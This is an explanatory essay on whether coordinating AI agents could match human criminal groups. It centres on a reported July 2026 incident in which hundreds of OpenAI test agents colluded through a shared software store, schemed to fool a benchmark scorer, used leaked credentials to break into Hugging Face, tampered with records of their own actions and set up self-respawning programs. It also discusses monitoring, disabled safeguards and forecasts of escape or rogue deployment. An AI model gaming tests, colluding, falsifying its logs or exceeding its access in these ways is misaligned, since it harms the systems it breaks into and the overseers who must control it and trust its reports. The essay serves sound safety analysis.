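# Could a group of coordinating AI agents be as dangerous as a group of human wrongdoers?

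## The question and the terms it needs

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. People increasingly run them in groups that share information and divide the work. In July 2026, roughly 700 agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Until then, the question of whether a group of coordinating agents could be as dangerous as a group of human wrongdoers had been largely theoretical.

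The comparison rests on the role of organisation in serious crime. One person can steal a car, but shipping stolen cars abroad every week takes a thief, a forger, a driver, a buyer and somebody who keeps them all paid and quiet. Organisation also slows such groups down, because recruits are hard to find, quarrel over money and sometimes talk to the police. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) noted that the pace of a human hacking team depends on how fast people can coordinate. They expected increasingly capable agents to plan, divide tasks and change course more easily. At the time, they knew of no example of advanced agents acting as a collective with goals or abilities of its own.

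Unlike gang members, agents also have no bodies, and they exist only while a computer, usually someone else's, runs them. It is unclear how much this protects people.

### Agents, instances and groups

An *AI agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. In each turn of the loop, the model reads the goal and the latest results, then picks an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, whose outcome it reads on the next turn. The loop lets a model pursue one goal over hundreds or thousands of steps.

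An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own working memory. Thousands of instances can share one model. Copying is cheap compared with training, and Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. A gang has to find and win over each new member, whereas whoever runs a model can just start another instance. The number of instances is limited by *compute*, meaning the processors and running time that an agent needs to exist and act. Compute always belongs to somebody, whether a laboratory, a cloud company or the owner of a hijacked server, and an agent stops running if it loses access to it.

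A *group of agents* is several instances that exchange information and divide work towards a shared objective. The press often calls this a "swarm". CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, gives the example of hospital agents that fetch patient records and coordinate admissions. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, uses "agentic AI" for much the same thing. Computer scientists use the term "multi-agent system", which *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines more broadly to include agents with competing objectives. Two trading agents that haggle over a price are a multi-agent system by that definition, but they are not a group as defined here. A thousand agents that each work alone on a separate task are not a group either, even if one company runs them all.

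AI agents can coordinate through simple tools such as a shared task list and messages. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has an experimental feature for teams of agents, and Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* gives the example of a programmer who asks for four teammates to rework parts of a program in parallel. Her session becomes the team lead, which starts four new instances and writes a shared list of tasks, each marked pending, in progress or completed. A teammate that finishes one task takes the next free one, but it cannot take a task that depends on unfinished work. A lock on the file keeps two teammates from claiming the same task at once. Agents send messages by writing to each other's mailboxes, which are ordinary files on the programmer's computer. Each teammate has its own working memory, so the others cannot use what it discovers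 until it writes it down.

The team lead in this example is a *coordinating agent*, an agent that assigns work to other agents. It splits up the job and combines the results. Its authority is looser than a gang leader's, because the teammates also write to one another directly and pick up tasks without being asked. An agent can also take on this role without being appointed. Wijk and colleagues describe one in the July attack that did so and sent out hundreds of assignments.

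Agents can also coordinate without mailboxes. Schroeder de Witt's definition includes agents that interact by changing a shared environment, for example by leaving a file where another agent will find it. Agents are often kept away from other systems in closed computing environments called *sandboxes*, but separate sandboxes do not fully separate agents that use the same outside service.

### How far agents act on their own

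Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research and opens the browser, while the agent suggests search terms. A consultant comments on a finished plan, which the agent then carries out, coming back with questions about preferences, while an observer can only watch.

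At the low end of this range, people direct each step. *Partial autonomy* is the middle of the range, where agents choose how to do a task and take many steps without human approval, while people supply the first task, the computers and the permissions. Products with partial autonomy are already on the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, includes only systems that can do most of their tasks independently and turn to a person for critical decisions.

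At the far end of the range, agents pursue something that nobody asked for. Feng and colleagues' scale does not cover this case, because it measures how little an agent needs its user, and even an agent whose user only observes is still working on that user's request. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, repeats an earlier finding that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The July attack does not refute this finding, because people had supplied the tasks, the machines and the permissions before the agents settled on a means that nobody wanted. An episode can therefore start in the middle of the range and have an outcome that belongs at the far end.

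*Misalignment*, the general word for such an outcome, means pursuing aims, or using means, that the developer and the user do not want. *Context-dependent misalignment* appears in some situations without being a lasting goal that the agent carries from one task to the next. For example, an agent might cheat when its task turns out to be impossible, then work honestly on the next one. This distinction matters a great deal to the comparison with human groups, because a terrorist network would not remain a threat for long if its members did not keep their cause from one day to the next.

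Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can take a very capable agent and make it consult its user before every action. If that is right, part of the danger of a group of agents depends on choices that people can change. But the result can differ from the design, as it did in July, when OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. And in a group the "user" may itself be an agent, as Feng and colleagues' definition allows. A worker agent that asks a coordinating agent for approval at every step has low autonomy on their scale, even if no person has reviewed anything, so an assessment of danger should count human approval. Claude Code has a mild version of this problem. In one mode a teammate has to send its plan to the team lead for approval, but according to Anthropic the software approves the plan on arrival, without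 the lead reviewing it. The teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts.

An agent's autonomy also differs from its reach, meaning what it is able to affect. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day unsupervised but whose only tool is a calculator. This agent has high autonomy but can't hurt anyone. An agent needs both autonomy and reach to cause harm, and the danger grows with the number of agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents go wrong and that interactions between agents add further risks.

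### Permitted coordination, collusion and other failures

The four programming teammates coordinate with permission. *Collusion* is coordination between agents that the people responsible for them forbade or did not know about. Both may use identical technology, including the files that hold the messages. Some cases are borderline. Claude Code's team feature is off by default, but once a user turns it on, teams can form without the user's request or confirmation. This still counts as permitted because the user accepted the feature, though it might surprise some users.

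Hammond and colleagues list collusion as one of three ways a system of several agents can fail. They sort the failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives match.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share an objective but cannot coordinate their actions to achieve it. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations when they shared a road, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies.

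*Conflict* occurs when agents with different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for some agent at no cost to the others. Hammond and colleagues cite tests by Piatti and colleagues (2024), in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best of 15 models, the shared resource survived in only 54% of runs. The models in both experiments are long out of date, so the figures illustrate the failures but are weak evidence of how common such failures are now.

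Finally, collusion is cooperation where people do not want it. The standard example is the German petrol market. Stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm that adjusts to its rivals can arrive at high, profitable prices on its own.

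Of these failures, collusion is the one that could turn harmless agents into a dangerous group. Miscoordination and conflict make any group of agents less effective, including one that is trying to cause harm.

The scheme also leaves out agents that do exactly what a criminal tells them, which the report on human wrongdoing must cover. A commentary in the journal *Science* in January 2026 defined a "malicious AI swarm" by five features, reproduced in ScienceBlog's *The Rise of the AI Swarms*: lasting identities and memory, coordination towards shared objectives, adaptation in real time, minimal human oversight, and deployment across platforms. None of these requires the agents to disobey anyone, so a swarm can have all five while working as its owner intends. That owner might be a person, a political party, a company or a state, according to Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will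 invade social media by mimicking human behavior*.

### What "comparable" means

People who call a group of agents "as dangerous as a gang" may have quite different things in mind. Four measures keep them apart.

*Scale of harm* is the amount of damage, counted in people killed or injured, money lost, and services interrupted. It has to include what a group could plausibly do as well as what it has done, because counting only past damage would make every new threat look harmless until it first succeeded.

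*Range of harms* is the number of different kinds of damage a group can do. Fraud, blackmail, sabotage, intimidation, assault and murder require different abilities, so a group that is excellent at one may be incapable of another.

*Self-direction* is the degree to which a group chooses its own aims and keeps to them. Hired thugs have little of it, while a gang that picks its own targets has a lot. A group with little self-direction can still be dangerous, because whoever directs it may be vicious. But the degree of self-direction affects whether catching that person would stop the group.

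*Durability under pressure* is a group's ability to keep operating and replace what it has lost when others try to stop it by arresting its members, seizing its money or cutting off its machines.

Suppose a group of agents takes as much money from small firms by sending false invoices as a street gang takes from the shopkeepers in its district. The two are equal in scale, but the agents have a much narrower range, because the gang can also smash windows and injure people, and its demands work largely because the shopkeepers know this. Either group might be more durable. An owner who discovers the agents on their machines can switch the machines off in a minute, while the gang may outlive the arrest of its leader. But if copies are running on computers that nobody has identified, the police may find the gang easier to stop. The three measures can't be converted into one another, and a single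 verdict on "dangerousness" would hide most of these differences.

A *human group* here means people organised to do serious wrong, and the term covers organisations with little in common. Street gangs tend to be local and rely on being physically present. Terrorist networks kill for a cause, and some of their members will die for it, which makes them more committed than most criminals. Ransomware crews, who lock up a victim's files and demand payment, may never meet one another or go anywhere near the victim. Influence operations, which flood social media with messages from invented people, have been more like office work. The Russian operation of 2016 needed hundreds of staff, according to ScienceBlog.

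Some observers think that comparing AI agents to humans is misleading. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told CBS News that a swarm resembles a colony of bees and might be better viewed as a single mind. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, prefers to compare agents to a tribe rather than a swarm, which is closer to what researchers of human groups already know. Hammond and colleagues give a reason to take the bee comparison seriously. A developer can give any number of agents exactly the same goal, whereas two people rarely want exactly the same thing, even on the same team. A gang therefore spends much of its effort holding together members who would each like a larger share.

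The choice of which human group to compare the agents with can decide the answer in advance. A group of agents seems severely limited next to a street gang because it can't act physically. That limitation matters less in a comparison with a ransomware crew, which does its work on other people's computers.

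## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in remotely, as a ransomware crew would, but they had not set out to attack anyone. OpenAI had given them a test of hacking skill, and their attempts to cheat on it led to the attack.

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers what the agents broke into and how the company responded. The other is an independent report by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. It covers how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI let the three researchers read about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged.

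### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a target program and one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to get a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that the break-in worked. According to the instructions, an agent that got the flag any other way would fail.

Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the flaw does not give access to the flag. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers put the share at about 30–40%. Across many attempts, however, OpenAI's models have solved all but 198 of the tasks (22%). A solved task cannot be impossible, so the developers' estimate may be too high, unless some of the solutions came from cheating.

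OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task. Agents were more likely to turn to forbidden methods when tasks were harder and when they could work on them for longer. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among the 198 that no model had solved.

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on the test, in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some agents had large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were instances of a single research model, which OpenAI did not plan to release. It had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. All of these agents could reach one shared service, an internal store from which they installed software.

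### Warning signs from May to July

Agents had been contacting one another through this store for two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a protein data file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

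On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store out of service. OpenAI then took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet realised that the agents were communicating on this scale or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

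Rebuilding the store erased the old messages, but it couldn't undo the training that the research model had gone through while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run and found that unauthorised communication had stayed at a roughly constant rate, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for work they did this way, which made the behaviour more likely.

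### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

On 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same store, and that evening it left a message there asking for ideas. Some agents had started another message board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it, and its own board soon became far more popular. One agent that posted there wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

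By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by type. Roughly 37,000 shared information or ideas and 19,000 asked questions or made requests, while fewer than 4,000 were about coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

Within an hour of the first message, one of the agents proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to fool this check. OpenAI was not running any such check, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have handed in the flags and received perfect scores.

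This mistake also affected how the agents treated one another. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its own flag, because they assumed the scorer would find the flag in the transcript and fail that agent whatever it did next. A poisoned agent seemed to have little left to lose, so it was a natural candidate for dangerous jobs.

### How the agents organised themselves

On the morning of 9 July, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board. It had a much larger budget, and PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes so it could take over the research. The second agent became the main coordinating agent. It wrote in its reasoning, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," and began assigning agents to different ways of fooling the scorer.

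It sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to a fifth on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were busy with Hugging Face. These figures understate its influence, because agents often passed on part of their work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that could be traced back to it.

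Some of the work put an agent's own task at risk. For instance, the group wanted to know what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer. An agent stops running at that point, so it could only leave something behind to inform the others, which might spoil its own result. The coordinating agent told several agents to recruit volunteers among those whose budgets were nearly gone. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent by telling it that it was poisoned anyway, that the results would "save hundreds", and that it should "please honor commit". Other agents persuaded a poisoned agent with a very large remaining budget to end its run early.

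The losses were real, at least in terms of the test. One agent, urged by another to volunteer, tried to force its machine to restart and never reported back. The others soon posted warnings not to repeat the experiment. But agents did not always put the group first. The agent that first suggested gathering information about the scorer prepared to do so when its turn came, then called it off because it decided the risk to its task was too great.

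The agents made up rules as they went along. An agent could post HOLD to ask the others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a plan, and shared work could have an owner. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner should replace the file. It announced a countdown to give the others time to veto, then put the copy in place, and the owner thanked it on returning. The chance to veto could also be a formality. Another agent gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Some agents ignored HOLD messages, and one agent reacted angrily when its work was apparently overwritten despite a HOLD.

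Useful habits took time to catch on. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it, but another had the same idea about five hours later and the practice spread. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Mistakes also spread between agents. Many tried to predict when their machines would next restart, and one that wrongly expected a wave of restarts persuaded others to rush their plans.

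Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a very long time. They are less certain that the coordination was worth the effort. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and some of their joint projects may have been distractions.

### The turn to Hugging Face

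The attack began as another attempt to learn about the scorer. Hugging Face hosts data from many AI tests, and the agents were searching it for records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a promising dataset from a similar test. Only approved users could open the dataset, so PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone on the board had a login.

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them for the other agents. Wijk and colleagues count two credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. For the rest of that day, the agents used both legitimate and illegitimate methods. Some applied for access to private datasets, and a few got it. Hugging Face's systems turned others away as bots.

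At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Another agent did the same and shared the method. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work to join in. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and found that over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Including agents that arrived later, about 700 took part. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of all messages and files on the board were about the attack.

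Around 16:00 UTC, an agent called JAN183411 managed to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It became one of the attack's coordinators, which gave agents separate "lanes" to work in. The earlier coordinating agent also sent some assignments, but it was looking for a link between Hugging Face and the machines that ran the test, and it seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent found none. According to OpenAI, the agents went in under 13 hours from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems.

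OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues found that understanding the scorer was the more important motive. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or the records of other agents, though the investigators did not have time to check this classification carefully. The second account fits the circumstances better, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. On either account, the agents wanted a passing score. They showed little interest in harming Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the break-in, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

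The attack lost most of its strength before anybody shut it down. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large number of agents, including JAN183411, stopped running at once. All 11 agents that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The remaining agents had also found little to help them with the scorer.

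Those agents could still do damage. They downloaded a large private file of test data on 12 July and copied some of Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July. Hugging Face locked them out later that day. One agent mistook the resulting errors for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

### What the agents reached and how OpenAI found out

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live services, and took full control of at least one. The agents obtained limited internal data, four private collections of source code, and credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network, and staff messaging system. They also proposed a change to the company's private code, but it never reached a live product.

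The attack affected other organisations less. The agents stored files and stolen credentials in an account at a company that OpenAI does not name. They also broke into a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and launched part of the attack from it. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July, agents regained administrator control of the software store. On 19 July, agents in later test runs reached much further into the company's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and got back into the store using material that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI says that this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, and that the incident did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products.

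For more than a week, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity inside the company, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because they were the ones the intruder had stolen. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

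### The conditions that made it possible

OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards because the test was meant to show the most that a model could do. The agents ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. They also had no standing instructions to stay within bounds and no second model to review risky actions before they happened, both of which OpenAI uses in its products.

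These protections might have made a large difference. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into off-limits systems during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the software and instructions from its coding product. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. But these results are preliminary, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed them. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, although they think it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. Even after a hundredfold reduction, a few agents might still be willing to attempt a break-in when tens of thousands run at once.

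The missing safeguards do not explain why the agents tried to break out. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once: impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. This is a fair description of July, but the individual conditions were not so rare. The agent that left the first note in May was looking for protein data, which has nothing to do with hacking, and its task was impossible only because the file was out of reach. OpenAI admits that it can't ensure every training problem is solvable in the intended way. It had also deliberately trained the model to be persistent and ready to work with others.

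The attack also relied on ordinary security weaknesses. The software store had previously unknown flaws and did not keep its users' activity separate. Hugging Face also had flaws, and its users had left credentials where anyone could find them. Nobody was watching the agents closely enough. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and it says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

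### The limits of the evidence

The independent investigation worked within limits that OpenAI had agreed to. It covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all its data came from the last week of that period. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or the later break-in at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. The list of what the agents compromised and what they left untouched therefore comes mainly from the companies involved.

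OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word and withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators say that no redaction affected anything important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge knowing, when they made judgement calls, that a harsh experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again.

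The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and the evidence available to them changed a great deal between visits. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. Those from the third visit covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board. To check that coverage, the investigators took 100 messages at random and found the likely sender of 99 among their transcripts. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

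Nobody could have read all this material in six days, because a single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. It made errors that they were slow to notice, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about, and once did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had been. Some of the agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions, though the investigators found only small-scale cases, in about 7% of the transcripts.

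These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators mainly used simple text searches to count the messages and identify the agents that had used the board, and other researchers could repeat those searches with the same data. The figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part, and the account of the agents' motives depends even more on the model's judgement.

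## The case that groups of agents are becoming as dangerous as human groups

The July attack hurt nobody and cost little. People who still see it as a sign that groups of agents are becoming as dangerous as gangs or terrorist networks are reasoning from what the agents managed to do, and from how fast AI systems improve. Different people supply different parts of the argument, which has four premises:

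1. Agents can organise.
2. Agents can come to act on harmful aims that nobody gave them.
3. Working over a network, or through people they reach over it, agents can do most of what human groups do.
4. Such a group can keep going when people try to stop it.

Human groups are dangerous because they combine these same properties: their members want something harmful, have the means to do it, and achieve more together than they could separately, and the group survives the arrest of a few of them. A group of agents with the same combination would match a human group on all four measures. Organisation would increase the scale of harm, reach would widen its range, aims of their own would make the agents self-directed, and the ability to keep going would make the group durable. But a single group must have all four properties at once. The conclusion doesn't follow if one group organises well and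 a different group is hard to shut down.

### What fails without each premise

Without organisation, a thousand agents are like lone offenders, who can't pass on a discovery or carry out a plan with several roles. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply to an older essay about AI takeover, suggests that bribing people, deploying military robots or stopping anyone from unplugging the machines would also require a central body that keeps an up-to-date picture of the world and plans from it. The July group had no such body, only several coordinators with different priorities. It still achieved a lot, though it attempted nothing as hard as those examples.

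If agents never act on harmful aims of their own, they are dangerous only by accident or when a person uses them to harm someone. In the second case, catching that person might end the danger.

If AI agents' reach is limited to computers, the conclusion would apply only to human groups that work through computers, such as ransomware crews, and not to terrorist networks, whose main threat is killing people.

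A group that people can easily stop is dangerous only until somebody notices it. It may still do serious damage in that time, since the July agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in about half a day, but it won't have the years that a mafia takes to build up money and influence.

### Organisation

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues made the theoretical argument that a group of agents may have dangerous capabilities, or even goals, that none of its members has. The July break-in is some evidence for the claim about capabilities, because it combined the discoveries of several agents.

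In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra described how such work accumulated. Dozens to hundreds of agents worked on each of the larger projects. In one, agents first tried to study the scorer and learned only that something had read an answer file. Later agents improved the method until they could see parts of the command that the scorer had run. Another project, an attempt to replace impossible tasks with solvable ones, failed during the period that Cotra studied. According to Cotra, OpenAI reported that agents running on a different model found the old messages on 19 July and got the method to work. They could use this knowledge after the agents that produced it were gone, much as members of a criminal organisation can use methods left by its founders.

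Maurice Chiodo, an academic at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the greatest threat from advanced AI may come from huge numbers of "semi-intelligent" systems that collude. The more familiar fear is a single superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. NDTV quotes only one sentence from Chiodo and doesn't give his reasoning, but the July attack fits his view fairly well. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, the research model behind most of the attack was roughly comparable in scale to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. If Chiodo is right, a company that tests its agents one at a time could miss the danger.

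Agents have also organised without permission on occasions other than the one in July. Franzen describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems took over a largely dormant German programmers' wiki. They left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 invented identities, trading answers and ways around the restrictions on them. Researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for forbidden messages. These cases make it hard to blame everything on one badly designed test. But they all involve OpenAI's agents, so they may reflect how that company trains its models more than how AI agents behave in general.

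### Aims that nobody gave them

Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that the models had not developed an agenda of their own. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepts this but is not reassured. He compares the July agents to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose makers tell it to make paperclips. It pursues that goal without limit, and the means it uses cause a catastrophe.

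On this reading, it is enough for agents to adopt a harmful intermediate aim, such as breaking into a company, because it seems useful for their assigned task, even if they have no malice. What happened in July already meets that standard, although the misalignment may have depended on the context. Some people argue that groups of agents drift towards larger goals, which would make them more like a terrorist network.

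David Krueger made a harsher comparison, telling CBS News to imagine prisoners whose handcuffs have come off and who can now cooperate more easily and contact allies outside the prison. OpenAI had likewise removed the usual safeguards for a test. The comparison implies that only restraints had kept the agents harmless. But it assumes too much about their motives, because people picture prisoners as already inclined to do wrong, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had little interest in harming Hugging Face.

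Cotra suspects that the agents ignored people only because of the situation they were in. The same models write poetry and give relationship advice, so they understand people well. The agents seem to have got the ideas for their projects from the paper on ExploitGym, which described an automated scorer. If the paper had described people reading the transcripts, as METR's staff do in its own tests, she thinks the agents would probably have tried just as ambitiously to deceive those people. Nobody can check this while OpenAI keeps the research model shut off.

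### Reach over a network

Earlier writers tied this premise to superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system that could hack software across the world, manipulate people and quickly make a fortune. The current version assumes much less capability. CBS News cites the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, as saying that a swarm could attack a large bank or utility company and so destabilise a country's finances or energy supply.

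*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif have already used AI models to help build a program that could take over accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Because humans directed the work, it is better evidence of what tools agents could obtain than of what they would do on their own.

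Agents with money could pay people to do things that software cannot. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, suggests in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that agents might find ways to obtain Bitcoin. He doubts that an AI system would have a clear motive of its own to hack a hospital, but finds it easier to imagine an adversary using such systems against essential services, for ransom or political reasons.

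### Keeping going under pressure

Aguirre also describes how agents might escape the company that made them. They could run on a cloud provider's computers, either paying for the service themselves or hiding among an unsuspecting customer's work. The company could then no longer switch them off.

The July agents did part of this. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, quoted Hugging Face's technical report on a "self-respawning fleet" of programs across 11 machines that would have survived a simple attempt to delete it. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. But the agents themselves depended on OpenAI's compute, and Cotra's team thinks the agents did not have the permissions to start new ones during the period it studied.

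John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers an escape "completely unrealistic" for now, because today's most capable models need massive data centres and few computers could host them. He would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. His objection is stronger against agents that spread between ordinary computers than against agents that hide inside a data centre already built to run them, which is the case that worries Cotra most.

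### Cotra's forecast of a hidden foothold

Cotra published an essay within days of the investigators' report. Platformer described the essay as one of two accounts that started a new debate about whether lawmakers should act faster to slow AI development.

She had wrongly assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that press reports of agents "leaving notes" were a garbled description of the summaries agents write for themselves, and that the agents wanted answer keys. She was also surprised that they were willing to take risks for one another, and that their attempts to falsify the records of their own actions were more sophisticated than any she had seen from agents before.

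She then wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The figure is a position on a scale, not a probability. Cotra's scale runs from a single agent editing a test so that it passes to agents taking over an AI company and then much more. She placed the attack by how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and lasting their forbidden projects were, and how much they deceived. The scale has no agreed units, so another expert could place the July attack much nearer the beginning. It also measures what agents are inclined to do, and agents inclined to take over a company may be unable to do so.

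Some readers thought Cotra was predicting a takeover within six months, so she expanded the essay on 30 August to explain what she meant. Her six-month prediction was about a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run on an AI company's computers without anyone having started them or knowing about them. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to set one up and keep it going within that time.

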